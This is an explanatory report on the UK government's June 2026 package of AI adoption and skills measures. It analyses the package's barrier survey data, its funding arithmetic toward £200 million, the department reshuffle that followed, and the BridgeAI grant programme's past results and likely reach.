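# The UK's £200 million AI adoption and skills package of June 2026

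## The June 2026 announcement and the problem it addresses

The UK's AI adoption and skills package is a set of government measures to get more British businesses using artificial intelligence and to train their workers. Ministers announced it on 8 June 2026 at the first AI Adoption Summit, which brought technology companies, trade unions and industry bodies to the Science Museum in London. They put the government's spending at more than £200 million. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, led the package through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, also spoke at the summit. Both wanted the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

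### What ministers announced

The press release for the day, the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, and the documents that came out with it contain a long list of measures. The main ones are these:

- BridgeAI, a programme of the public grant-giving agency Innovate UK, will award grants from a £100 million fund so that British businesses can test British-made AI in their live operations.
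- AI Skills Boost, which government and industry run together, offers free online AI training to every adult, and nine companies, among them Cisco, IBM and Deloitte, plan to help extend training to employers.
- The Tech Town programme, under which Barnsley in South Yorkshire is testing AI across local services, businesses and training, will expand.
- Each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has designated for faster building of AI data centres, will receive £5 million to help local firms adopt AI and train local workers.
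- The Early Careers Jobs Alliance will bring unions and employers together to redesign entry-level jobs, with Mike Clancy of the Prospect union and Katie Gallagher of the trade body Manchester Digital as co-chairs.
- The Spärck AI Scholarships, for master's students, will sponsor up to 50 more placements in industry.
- The AI Champions, industry figures whom the government appointed to promote AI in particular sectors, have written adoption plans for those sectors.
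- An advisory AI Growth Lab will bring regulators and businesses together to work out how existing rules apply to AI products, beginning with legal services.
- A consortium on AI assurance, meaning the work of measuring and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, will write guidance.
- The AI Economics Institute, a research body inside government under the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, will study what AI does to jobs, productivity and growth, using data that more than 30 companies have agreed to share.
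- A new prize, also under Johnson, will go to organisations that use AI to help workers adapt or to create new jobs.

*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) also announced free summer AI bootcamps for school leavers in the North West with few or no qualifications. Those who complete the course are guaranteed an apprenticeship. Kendall also told employers that workers should have a say in how their workplaces adopt AI, which is why a union leader co-chairs one of the schemes.

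### How the package came about

The government started with training. On 9 June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched a partnership with technology companies to give 7.5 million workers AI skills by 2030, according to the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, met Amazon, BT, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Sage and others for a first round of talks that week, the UK government reported. Later that month ministers published the Industrial Strategy, which selects eight sectors for growth, including advanced manufacturing and financial services.

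On 28 January 2026, Kendall expanded the partnership, raising its target to 10 million workers and adding partners including Cisco, the NHS and the Federation of Small Businesses. The UK government's announcement, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, also stated the aim of making Britain the fastest-adopting country in the G7. The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), repeated the aim a day later. It already listed the £5 million for each AI Growth Zone and a 2025 Budget plan to expand BridgeAI, so some of what ministers presented in June was not new.

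Reeves took up the G7 aim seven weeks after Kendall, saying in her *Mais Lecture 2026* at Bayes Business School in London on 17 March that she wanted "the fastest rate of AI adoption of any country in the G7". She promised an AI Adoption Summit later in the year and announced the AI Economics Institute. Neither Reeves in that lecture nor Kendall at the summit gave a date for reaching the goal or said which survey would be used to judge whether it had been met. The phrase is also ambiguous, because it could mean the fastest growth in AI use or the largest share of firms using AI.

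### What counts as adoption

AI adoption means the use of AI by a business in its work, but it is hard to decide how much use should count. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the survey behind most of the government's claims about barriers, counted any firm that used at least one kind of AI technology, even if only in a pilot. About one firm in six qualified, but on average only 30% of the staff in those firms used AI. The survey also missed people who use AI at work without their employer's knowledge, because interviewers spoke only to whoever oversaw the firm's technology. Statisticians at the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, say the measurement of AI use is still evolving, in the UK and abroad.

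The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published on the day of the summit, calls for "deep adoption", which means redesigning processes, products or whole business models around AI. A firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but deep adoption would be something like a factory production line that adjusts its own maintenance and energy use in real time. The government argues that deep adoption is harder to get right and worth far more than simpler uses.

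DSIT's figures suggest that most use was shallow. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it to process or generate language, while 7% had agentic AI, systems that can carry out tasks with little human direction. Although 56% thought their employees had become more productive, 77% had seen no change in revenue. This is weak evidence that redesign pays better, because the figures are firms' own estimates and revenue had had little time to change. Three-quarters of the firms using language tools either had adopted them within the past year or were still piloting them.

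### Why firms hold back

IFF Research and Technopolis Group carried out the survey for DSIT. Between 12 February and 2 May 2025, they interviewed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the business population by size and sector. They then spoke to 100 of the firms at greater length. Fieldwork ended thirteen months before the summit, so the answers reflect firms' views of an earlier generation of AI tools.

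Interviewers asked firms which factors prevented them from adopting AI, now or in the past, and then how significant each one was. The table pairs the six barriers that matter most here with the measures that seem meant to remove them. The government states some of these pairings, and the others follow from what the measures do.

| Barrier | Firms citing it | Of those, share calling it significant | Measures aimed at it |
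|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71% | 62% | AI Champions' plans, BridgeAI trials, companies' shared data, the prize |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | AI Skills Boost, Growth Zone funding, scholarships |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | BridgeAI's links to AI suppliers |
| Unclear rules | 28% | 72% | Advisory AI Growth Lab |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | BridgeAI grants, Growth Zone funding, free training |
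| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | AI assurance consortium, Early Careers Jobs Alliance, the prize |

DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the minority of firms that raised them. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough share of all firms for which each barrier was significant. Having found no use comes to about 44% and skills to 36%, against 18% for ethics and 17% for cost. The government is right to put use cases and skills at the top of its list, but it leaves out the lack of tools, which comes third by the same calculation, at about 31%.

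The 71% of firms that agreed with the statement "We have not identified a use for AI in our organisation" may not have looked for one, or may have looked and found nothing worth having. The government treats the figure as a gap in knowledge, to be closed when managers find out which parts of the business could benefit, but some of these firms may be right that they have no use for AI. Half of all the businesses (51%) did not see AI as relevant to them. Firms with no plans to adopt AI were the most likely to say they had not identified a use (81%), whereas firms already using it most often recalled a lack of skills. One mid-sized retailer found it hard to picture what AI would do in a shop. Good examples from similar shops might change that retailer's mind, and the government points to an evidence review which found that learning from peers has generally been effective in spreading technology.

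Much of the package will also fail to reach these firms. In construction, retail, transport and hospitality, between 86% and 90% of firms neither used AI nor planned to. The AI Champions' plans and the new BridgeAI grants are for the Industrial Strategy sectors, which include none of these four. The government has a reason for this focus, since the five sectors in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sees the greatest potential for productivity gains from AI all fall within the strategy. But helping leading sectors make deeper use of AI will do little to raise the national count of firms using it, because that count gives every firm equal weight.

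Skills are a more straightforward case, since free courses can address a lack of knowledge, but they address only part of it. The foundation courses in AI Skills Boost, some of which take less than 20 minutes, teach people to use simple tools for tasks such as drafting text. Firms told DSIT's interviewers that they also struggled to judge which tools to try. The technology lead at one large retailer in Wales knew more about AI than anyone else in the business but still did not know what was on the market. Short courses for staff will also not fix a lack of management skills, which around 40% of firms named as a barrier to AI in research cited by DSIT's *Technology Adoption Review*. About as many firms named the skills of their workforce.

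Basic AI tools are cheap or free. Among businesses that used or planned to use AI and could put a figure on their spending in 2024, the median was £2,000, and nearly a third of all such businesses had spent nothing. But of the large firms that cited cost as a problem, 90% called it significant, compared with 72% of the smallest. This would make sense if the expense comes from fitting AI into complicated operations, and it gives some support to spending the biggest sum on trials inside working businesses.

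The government reports that policy and regulatory uncertainty came up in nearly 60% of responses to an earlier call for evidence, but in DSIT's representative survey the figure was 28%. People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, and those who do tend to have a grievance. Concern was higher in finance and real estate, where 81% of the firms citing unclear rules called them a significant barrier, so starting the scheme with one heavily regulated profession is at least reasonable.

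The measures match ethical concerns least closely. Firms can use assurance to find out whether a recruitment tool is biased, which was one worry raised in the interviews. Another was job losses. A small construction business could not see what AI would do for it without one of its staff losing their job. To address this worry, which no technical check can resolve, the package relies on the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, the prize and Kendall's appeal to employers to consult their staff.

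In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves gave a different list: access to high-quality data, regulatory uncertainty and commercialisation, by which she meant turning British strengths in finance into AI products that sell. Only 21% of firms in the survey reported problems with their data, and commercialisation concerns companies that make AI more than those deciding whether to buy it. The package is meant to help British businesses use AI and to find customers for British AI firms, and BridgeAI, its largest item, combines the two aims.

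### Who runs it now

Neither minister stayed in office long enough to carry out the package. Andy Burnham had become prime minister by 20 July 2026, six weeks after the summit. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kendall and Reeves among those who left government. John Healey became Chancellor. Jonathan Reynolds took charge of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT since September 2025, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with the right to attend Cabinet.

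The government also broke up DSIT, and ministers set out the changes on 22 July in a fact sheet, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. BIST is the old business and trade department, renamed and given responsibility for science and innovation. Digital government went to the culture department. Two days later, Burnham named Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as chair of an AI Taskforce that will direct the government's AI strategy from the centre of government, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

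The UK government's page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* shows where responsibility for business adoption of AI went, which the fact sheet does not. Narayan is responsible for "economy-wide adoption" and the AI Growth Zones as a BIST minister, and for the AI Economics Institute, jointly with the Treasury, as a Cabinet Office minister.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She argued that reorganisations cost time and money, that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one, and that an AI minister split between two departments would find it harder to coordinate policy than one backed by a single department. Most of her examples concern the government's own use of technology. The break-up may do less damage to the June package, since Narayan knows the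 work from DSIT and is responsible for adoption in one department and strategy in the other. However, neither half of his portfolio names AI Skills Boost or the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, so it is less clear where those two parts of the package belong.

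## Where the £200 million goes

The £200 million is a total for several schemes. There is no single £200m fund, although Computer Weekly described one in *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). The government did not publish a breakdown with the announcement. Readers have to assemble one from the press release and the interim response to the AI Champions, both dated 8 June, and the two documents do not list the same items.

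### The sums ministers named

Ministers attached a figure to five measures. They gave no spending period for any of them.

| Measure | Sum | Where the government gave it | How it placed the sum in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAI | £100m | UK government, press release; UK government, interim response | A separate item |
| New initiatives, including more Tech Towns | £53m | Press release | "A further £53 million" |
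| AI Growth Zones | £5m for each zone | Press release | A separate item |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20m | Interim response | Part of the "over £200 million", with no link to any smaller sum |
| Spärck AI Scholarships | £4m | Both | "This will also include", straight after the £53m |

At £5 million each, the five Growth Zones cost £25 million. On 22 May, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the government had announced five zones, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). They are Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, Anglesey in North Wales, a South Wales cluster running from Newport to Bridgend, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), an update published two days after the summit, still gives the total as five.

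### Whether they reach £200 million

BridgeAI, the new initiatives and the five zones come to £178 million. The Alliance and the scholarships may be extra, or their money may come out of the £53 million. The government left this unclear, and the total changes accordingly:

| | £4m for scholarships inside the £53m | £4m for scholarships on top |
|---|---|---|
| £20m for the Alliance inside the £53m | £178m | £182m |
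| £20m for the Alliance on top | £198m | £202m |

The named sums exceed £200 million only if the scholarships and the Alliance are both extra. The wording suggests that the £4 million for scholarships is part of the £53 million, since "This will also include" comes directly after that figure and most readers would take "this" to refer to it, though it could also mean the whole package. The £4 million makes little difference either way. If the £53 million includes the scholarships but not the Alliance, the total is £198 million. Ministers gave no figure for some measures, such as the prize and the advisory AI Growth Lab, and these could easily account for the remaining £2 million.

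The Alliance's £20 million is probably separate from the £53 million, because the total is then within about £2 million of the headline figure wherever the scholarships belong. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no minister appears to have confirmed it. The £53 million could instead include the Alliance, which is a new initiative and is missing from the press release, even though the release mentions scholarships that cost a fifth as much. In that case, around £20 million of the package would have no published purpose.

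A different count of zones would not explain why the lower totals fall short of £200 million. If the £53 million includes both the Alliance and the scholarships, the government would need ten Growth Zones to exceed £200 million, twice as many as it had.

The answer also affects how much is left for the Tech Towns. Asian Voice's *UK plans £100m boost for AI-business matchmaking scheme* (2026) reports that the government was considering up to five new ones. If the £53 million funds nothing else, five towns could get at most £10.6 million each. If it also funds the Alliance and the scholarships, £29 million remains, or less than £6 million a town, and any other new initiative would have to come out of that too.

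### How much of it is new

The UK government had already announced the £25 million for the Growth Zones. It promised North Wales its £5 million in November 2025 and later extended the offer to every zone. The plan to expand BridgeAI also predates the package, but the £100 million figure seems to have appeared only in June. The remaining measures, which ministers apparently first announced in June, total between £53 million and £77 million, depending on what the £53 million includes.

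The BridgeAI figure is also easy to misread. In a March report for Innovate UK, the technology innovation centre Digital Catapult (2026) described the existing programme as drawing on £100 million from Innovate UK and from a fund run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which includes Innovate UK. At the time of the June summit, ministers spoke of expanding BridgeAI "with £100m", which most naturally means a second £100 million on top of the first.

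Ministers did not say in either document whether the Treasury gave departments any extra money. The Treasury normally sets departmental budgets in spending reviews and adjusts them at Budgets. The summit was neither, so DSIT and Innovate UK were probably dividing up money they already had. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, including work on DSIT's behalf. BridgeAI's £100 million could be about 6% of that existing allocation, but the government has not confirmed the link.

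No published answer appears to settle whether the £200 million was additional funding. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that an urgent question about the break-up of DSIT had put the new government under pressure to clarify its funding for AI and science.

Reallocated money can still be well spent. But if DSIT or UKRI took it from other AI work, the package's benefit is only the difference between what the money achieves in the package and what it would have achieved in that other work.

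### What "ringfenced" commits the government to

Ringfenced money is reserved for one purpose, so officials cannot use it to fill a gap elsewhere. On the same day, the government applied the word to the £53 million alone in its press release and to the whole package in its interim response.

The ringfence is not a legal guarantee in either case, but an administrative decision that the ministers who made it, or their successors, can reverse. It protects the purpose of the money but does not fix who will receive it or when. Spending plans can also change. When the government announced UKRI's money for DSIT, officials noted that the activities it would pay for were "subject to change as delivery plans are finalised".

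The lack of a spending period weakens the promise further. If ministers had promised £50 million a year for four years, anyone could check after twelve months whether they had kept to it. As it stands, a scheme that has spent very little by December 2026 may be late or on schedule. The Alliance is a partial exception because it has a timetable for its work, with a final report due in summer 2027.

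Two later events made the ringfence somewhat less secure. The department that made the promise no longer exists, and its successors inherited its budgets along with its other commitments. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October, ministers also looked ahead to another spending review, which will let them reopen any of the £200 million still unspent by then. However, Kendall had called the money an "initial government investment" in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, which suggests that she at least expected more to follow.

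### Other funds that look similar

TechFirst, DSIT's technology training programme for young people, is the easiest to confuse with the package because it has its own £200 million. The government's interim response listed it under "the wider package", between AI Skills Boost and the scholarships. *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), by the industry body techUK, also included it among the headline measures. The four sums in that list add up to £324 million. But TechFirst's funding cannot be the £200 million for adoption, since that would leave almost nothing for BridgeAI or the rest, and the programme had already reached more than 100,000 young people by June.

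The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) came out on the day of the summit. It is worth more than £1.1 billion and supports companies that design chips, with little direct bearing on whether an ordinary firm uses AI. techUK sets out its parts:

- £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, for a venture capital fund
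- £120 million for an innovation programme
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research on hardware security

These add up to £1.118 billion, so this headline figure is easy to check. The £1.3 billion in The Next Web's article *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* combines the plan with the adoption package, which accounts for only about 15% of the total.

On 31 August, Healey opened the first competitions under another £100 million scheme, the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. Like BridgeAI, it favours British AI companies, but the state is the customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) lists four subjects: NHS productivity, more efficient computing, defence, and the security of AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named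 the first two winners on 2 December. Arondite has a £3.1 million contract to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers, and Doubleword has £2 million over 18 months to make running AI models cheaper for government. By then the scheme had grown to £180 million.

Part of that growth came from a larger package that Healey set out on 24 October, four days before his Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) put the package at more than £600 million, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put it at more than £700 million on Budget day. Most of the package is unrelated to business adoption. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists items with fixed sums totalling £583 million, of which £415 million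 is for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute.

Two items in the October package resemble the June measures. Local AI partnerships with mayoral authorities will receive £30 million to support businesses and train workers, and the government will spend £10 million a year to study how AI changes jobs. The October package is at least three times the size of the June one, but it probably contains much less money for AI adoption.

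### How far £200 million goes

Recent official estimates put the number of private businesses in the UK at between 5 and 6 million. Divided equally, £200 million would give each of them £33 to £40, compared with median AI spending of £2,000 in DSIT's survey. About three-quarters of UK businesses have no employees, and excluding them raises the average to roughly £140. If the government spreads the money over the four years to 2029/30, as UKRI is doing with its AI budget, each employer would get about £35 a year.

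Using OECD figures, the government estimates that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to economic output by 2030. The package costs less than 0.4% of the lower figure, so it could pay for itself by producing a very small part of that gain. But ministers must also be counting on businesses to pay for nearly all of the adoption.

The money will not be spread evenly among businesses. Half of it is for BridgeAI, whose grants go to particular projects. If those grants averaged £100,000, to take an illustrative figure, the fund would pay for about 1,000 projects in a country with well over a million employers. Some of that money would go to AI suppliers. Another £25 million goes to five areas, so a small manufacturer in Lanarkshire may get help that an identical one in Norwich does not. Neither the Alliance's £20 million nor the scholarships' £4 million goes directly towards firms'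 AI costs. Ministers have not said how much of the £200 million, if any, will go to AI Skills Boost, the only measure open to every adult in the country.

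## The £100 million BridgeAI fund

BridgeAI gets half of the package's money and is the part that comes closest to paying firms to use AI. Its grants fund joint projects in which a business with a problem tries a tool made by a British AI company. Innovate UK has run the programme since 2023, so there is some evidence of what another £100 million might achieve, though it is more limited than it appears from the headline figures.

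### How a project would work

In its interim response to the AI Champions, the UK government said Innovate UK will use the fund to link British AI companies with businesses that want to use their products. Each pair will apply together for a grant to test the product in "live operational environments". Innovate UK does not appear to have published the size of the grants, the share of costs they will cover or the criteria for choosing between applications.

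An earlier competition shows how the matching can work. In spring 2025, under Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Innovation Exchange*, four organisations each set a problem for AI firms to solve. One was United Living, a construction and infrastructure company whose staff checked by hand that crews had restored a site properly after working on it. The process had four steps, according to the competition rules and the programme's annual report, Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026):

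1. United Living described its problem and the tool it wanted, which had to find defects in images of a site and work with the company's existing Microsoft software.
2. AI firms applied for a grant, explaining their method, how mature their technology was and how they would protect the company's data.
3. Innovate UK chose 20 AI suppliers across the four problems to pitch to a panel. The organisations that had set the problems helped to judge the proposals against fixed criteria.
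4. The winner for each problem received £50,000 and had up to five months to build a prototype, working closely with the organisation that wanted it.

The business will be a joint applicant to the new fund, whereas in the 2025 competition the AI firm applied and the business only set the problem. The partners will also now have to go beyond a prototype and put the tool into daily use.

Live use is a much harder test than a study. UKRI's *Over £7 million awarded to help AI boost growth in the UK* lists the BridgeAI awards of January 2025, including a project by Miel Bakery, a small London business, and Oxford Cognitive Labs. They wanted to find out whether past sales could predict how much of each product to bake. A wrong forecast in a study like that would not affect what the bakery sold, but in a live trial the bakery would bake to the forecast, and a mistake would leave it with bare shelves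 or unsold bread. It would also learn whether its bakers trusted the forecasts and how much waste the forecasts prevented.

### What the first £100 million paid for

When Innovate UK (2023) launched BridgeAI in April 2023, it chose agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries because these sectors used little AI and had a lot to gain from it. The first competition offered small and medium-sized firms up to £50,000 each for studies of four to six months with an AI developer or an academic organisation. A later competition, Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Supply Chain Demonstrator*, offered £2 million for tools to make supply chains more efficient, and one winner aimed to cut food waste among manufacturers.

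Most of the money went to grants, but the programme also gave businesses several kinds of expert help. The table uses Innovate UK's figures for the end of 2025.

| Support | What businesses received | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Some or all of the cost of an AI project | £74.6m for 417 projects involving 824 organisations |
| Vouchers | Up to £15,000 of help from data scientists (as much as 31 days), or up to £5,000 of supercomputer time | 90 vouchers |
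| Scientific advisers | Up to 16 hours of advice from a specialist | 252 companies |
| Accelerators | Technical and business advice for startups working on problems that larger companies set | 43 startups, 14 larger companies |
| Standards training | Courses on managing AI and information security, with three days of consultancy for some | 171 SMEs trained, 20 given consultancy |
| Other courses | Online and in-person training, from AI ethics to leadership | More than 1,700 completions across the programme |

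The UK government has promised support with skills and AI assurance alongside the new grants but has not described it, so the earlier version of that support is the best guide. In that version, BSI, the UK's national standards body, provided standards training centred on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. For firms that won consultancy, a BSI adviser compared their practices with a standard and drew up a plan to close the gaps. Hoppa, which manages documents for the property and construction industries, used the advice to make its checks for information security risks more systematic.

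This kind of support can make a firm more careful and reassure its customers, but it does not establish whether a particular tool gives the right answers, which is what a business most needs to know before using it in live operation. It is also unclear who pays for the support. Ministers described the £100 million as a fund for grants in the interim response, but their press release could be read to mean that the money also covers the support.

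Innovate UK (2026) reports that the first BridgeAI programme supported more than 5,000 organisations in three years. The more detailed part of its annual report attributes £74.6 million of grants to 417 projects involving 824 organisations, an average of about £179,000 and two organisations per project. The headline results give 820 AI projects for the same £74.6 million, which would make the average grant about £91,000. Innovate UK probably counted organisations as projects in the headline. It may instead have added work done through vouchers, advisers and accelerators, but the grant money would still have gone to 417 projects.

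Most of the 5,000 organisations received something much smaller. Those that got a grant, a voucher, an adviser, an accelerator place or standards training add up to about 1,400, or fewer if some got more than one of these. The other 3,600 or more presumably took a course, went to an event or used the programme's online guides.

### Who gains and loses from the change of sectors

The second BridgeAI will focus on the eight Industrial Strategy sectors: advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. Of the four original sectors, only the creative industries are on this list. Farming is still partly covered, because UKRI counts agricultural technology under advanced manufacturing in its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027. Construction and transport are no longer priorities,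 and a business like Miel Bakery would probably struggle to qualify. But ministers have not said that firms outside the eight sectors are ineligible, and a builder might still qualify through a clean energy project, for example.

Innovate UK originally picked sectors because they were behind in AI adoption, but the government now prefers sectors that are ahead, on the grounds that they have the most to gain. Firms in these sectors are also more likely to have the data and technical staff that a live trial needs, and customers such as banks and drug companies can afford to keep buying from an AI startup.

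Many of these firms, however, would have tried AI anyway. A grant makes the most difference to a project that would not go ahead without it. A bank has the money and the motive to test a fraud detection tool by itself, so a grant may do little more than lower its costs. A small building firm is much less likely to run a trial without a grant, but also more likely to find that the tool is not worth keeping. Which group offers better value depends on how many grant winners would have gone ahead without the money, and ministers have published no estimate of this. Innovate UK could reduce the problem by favouring smaller firms within the eight sectors.

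Some AI companies lose out too. Digital Catapult, which ran the accelerators, was still focusing on construction and food production in 2025. Startups that built products for those industries with BridgeAI's help may now have to find new customers without it.

### What another £100 million could buy

If all of the £100 million goes on grants, the number of projects will depend on grant size, which has varied widely. The £7 million that UKRI announced in January 2025 went to 120 projects, an average of about £58,000 each. *Innovate UK Launches £100m BridgeAI Programme*, a notice from the local business partnership Greater Lincolnshire LEP, describes a £32 million competition in which collaborative projects could seek between £700,000 and £1.2 million.

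| Grant per project | Where the figure comes from | Projects from £100m |
|---|---|---|
| £58,000 | Average of the January 2025 awards | About 1,700 |
| £91,000 | £74.6m divided by the headline 820 projects | About 1,100 |
| £179,000 | £74.6m divided by 417 projects | About 560 |
| £700,000 | Smallest collaborative grant in the £32m competition | About 140 |

Trials in working factories or banks will probably cost more than prototypes, so the lower half of the table seems the better guide. If Innovate UK again spends about three-quarters of the money on grants and the rest on other support, at £179,000 each it could fund roughly 420 projects, the same as before.

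In January 2026, the UK government promised that the expanded BridgeAI would help "thousands of businesses put AI to work" before the end of this Parliament. With grants of £179,000 and one adopting business in each project, £100 million would reach about 560 businesses. The government can keep its promise only if most of these businesses get lighter help, such as a course or a few hours of advice, or if grants are much smaller than they used to be.

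Grants usually cover only part of a project's cost. Innovate UK's competition for AI training tools, *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*, let small firms claim up to 70% of the eligible costs of a feasibility study, medium-sized firms up to 60% and large firms up to 50%. At the top rate, a small firm with eligible costs of £130,000 would receive £91,000 and pay the remaining £39,000 itself.

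Each partner in a joint project has its own rate. The next table applies the same rates to an invented project by a small AI company and a large manufacturer, with costs chosen to bring the total grant to the past average of £179,000.

| Partner | Its costs | Share covered | Grant | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI company | £170,000 | 70% | £119,000 | £51,000 |
| Large manufacturer | £120,000 | 50% | £60,000 | £60,000 |
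| Both | £290,000 | 62% | £179,000 | £111,000 |

The AI company gets two-thirds of the grant in this example, because it does more of the work and has the higher rate. The partners add 62p of their own for every pound of public money, so £100 million spent this way would bring in about £62 million from firms. UKRI aims for at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money across its work on government priorities, over five years or more. For BridgeAI to reach that ratio, most of the private money would have to come after the trials, when investors back the AI companies or customers expand their use.

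The new fund's rates could be higher or lower than these. Innovate UK paid up to 100% of costs in the 2025 matching competition, where no grant exceeded £50,000. But it normally pays a smaller share as a product gets closer to market, and a live trial is closer to market than a feasibility study. If the rate were 50% for both partners, they would have to contribute another £179,000 to match the grant.

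### Whether the grants raise productivity

Innovate UK mostly publishes counts of activity, such as grants awarded and courses completed, but it also reports some results from participants. Between 60% and 70% of voucher recipients reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency, and 69% of SMEs with a scientific adviser reported measurable technical or organisational progress. These results are mildly encouraging, but firms tend to speak well of free help, "progress" could mean anything from a new plan to a working product, and Innovate UK gives no figures for similar firms that had no support.

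The accelerators give better evidence of whether trials lead to lasting use. Their 43 startups built 24 proofs of concept and 19 basic working products, but Innovate UK appears to count only three continuing partnerships between startups and the larger companies that had set the problems. Most of the trials with larger companies therefore seem to have gone no further. Innovate UK describes 93% of the startups as still growing and operational, so many must have found other customers or investors.

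The case studies have more impressive numbers. MapMortar, which automates building surveys, reports productivity gains of up to 40% in early pilots. Papermill, which won a £142,000 grant, expects its design tool to cut the time a software company needs to set up a customer's platform from around two hours to under five minutes. A company that sets up one platform a week would save less than two hours a week. Each figure covers a single task and concerns a product the firm is selling.

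Innovate UK had asked for firmer evidence than this in its 2025 matching competition. The Bicycle Association, a trade body, wanted a tool that would cut the time its members spent searching market data by 25% within six months and increase the number of active users fivefold. The annual report includes favourable comments from the AI supplier but no figure for either target. It may have come out too soon to include them, since projects could run until the end of February 2026 and Innovate UK published the report in March. However, Innovate UK's *BridgeAI three years on*, an account of the launch event, calls participants' testimonials "concrete evidence" of AI's capacity to create jobs, although a few selected success stories are not enough to show this.

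A good evaluation would not be difficult to design. Innovate UK scores applications and warns that some high-scoring ones will miss out when the money runs short. Researchers could compare firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one, tracking both groups' sales and output per worker for several years. The groups would have been about equally promising at the start, so most of any later difference would be due to the grants. Innovate UK has time to build this comparison into the new fund before it makes the first awards.

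Earlier schemes show that money alone may not be enough. Help to Grow: Digital offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved business software. The government opened it in January 2022 and closed it to new applicants in February 2023, after few firms had taken it up. A discount only helps a firm that knows what it wants to buy, and most firms in DSIT's survey had not identified any use for AI. BridgeAI instead starts from a firm's problem and brings in someone who might solve it. In that respect it is closer to Made Smarter, a programme for small manufacturers that began in North West England and combines specialist advice with part-funded grants.

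The UK government bases its case partly on a quick review of existing studies that favoured peer learning, but ministers do not say how large the effects were. The review is stronger evidence for BridgeAI's workshops, which 890 people had attended by the end of 2025, than for its grants. Other manufacturers learn very little from a trial in one factory unless someone publishes the results, and a firm that has gained an advantage over its competitors may prefer not to share them.

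The government also argues that support aimed at particular sectors does more good than support for the whole economy. The sources it cites mainly show that barriers differ between sectors and between large and small firms. That is a sensible reason to expect tailored support to work better, but it is not a direct comparison of the two approaches.

### The case for and against British suppliers only

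Ministers want to "match British companies with British AI", which implies that the fund will not pay for trials of foreign tools. BridgeAI affects which AI tools private businesses choose, whereas the state is the customer in the Sovereign AI competition that HM Treasury announced in August.

The government has not defined "British AI" for this purpose. In past competitions, Innovate UK generally accepted only UK-registered lead organisations that would carry out the project in this country and planned to make commercial use of the results from a British base or in the British market. The UK subsidiary of an American company could pass that test, as could a British company whose product runs on an American model.

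The argument for the condition is that British AI companies struggle to grow. By Innovate UK's count, there were 5,862 of them in 2024. More than 90% were SMEs, and 82% of the companies that specialise in AI were still at an early stage. Such companies often lack a first big customer, because large businesses are wary of relying on an unproven supplier and would rather someone else went first. If public money covers part of the cost of the first trial, the supplier can cite that trial when selling to other customers. NavLive, which makes a handheld 3D scanner, says an Innovate UK grant scheme helped it attract venture capital. Sara El-Hanfy, Innovate UK's director of AI and digital, wants BridgeAI to help build the country's "next generation of AI giants", and Narayan has linked the programme to the goal of depending less on foreign technology.

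The condition mostly restricts the businesses that have to use the tools. Many of the AI products firms already know are American, so a grant for British products only could lead a firm to choose a second-best tool and drop it when the money runs out. The fund may also favour building new tools over using existing ones. In its competition for training tools, Innovate UK refused to fund projects that did not require research and development. Under a similar rule, a firm that could solve its problem with an ordinary software subscription would get no funding.

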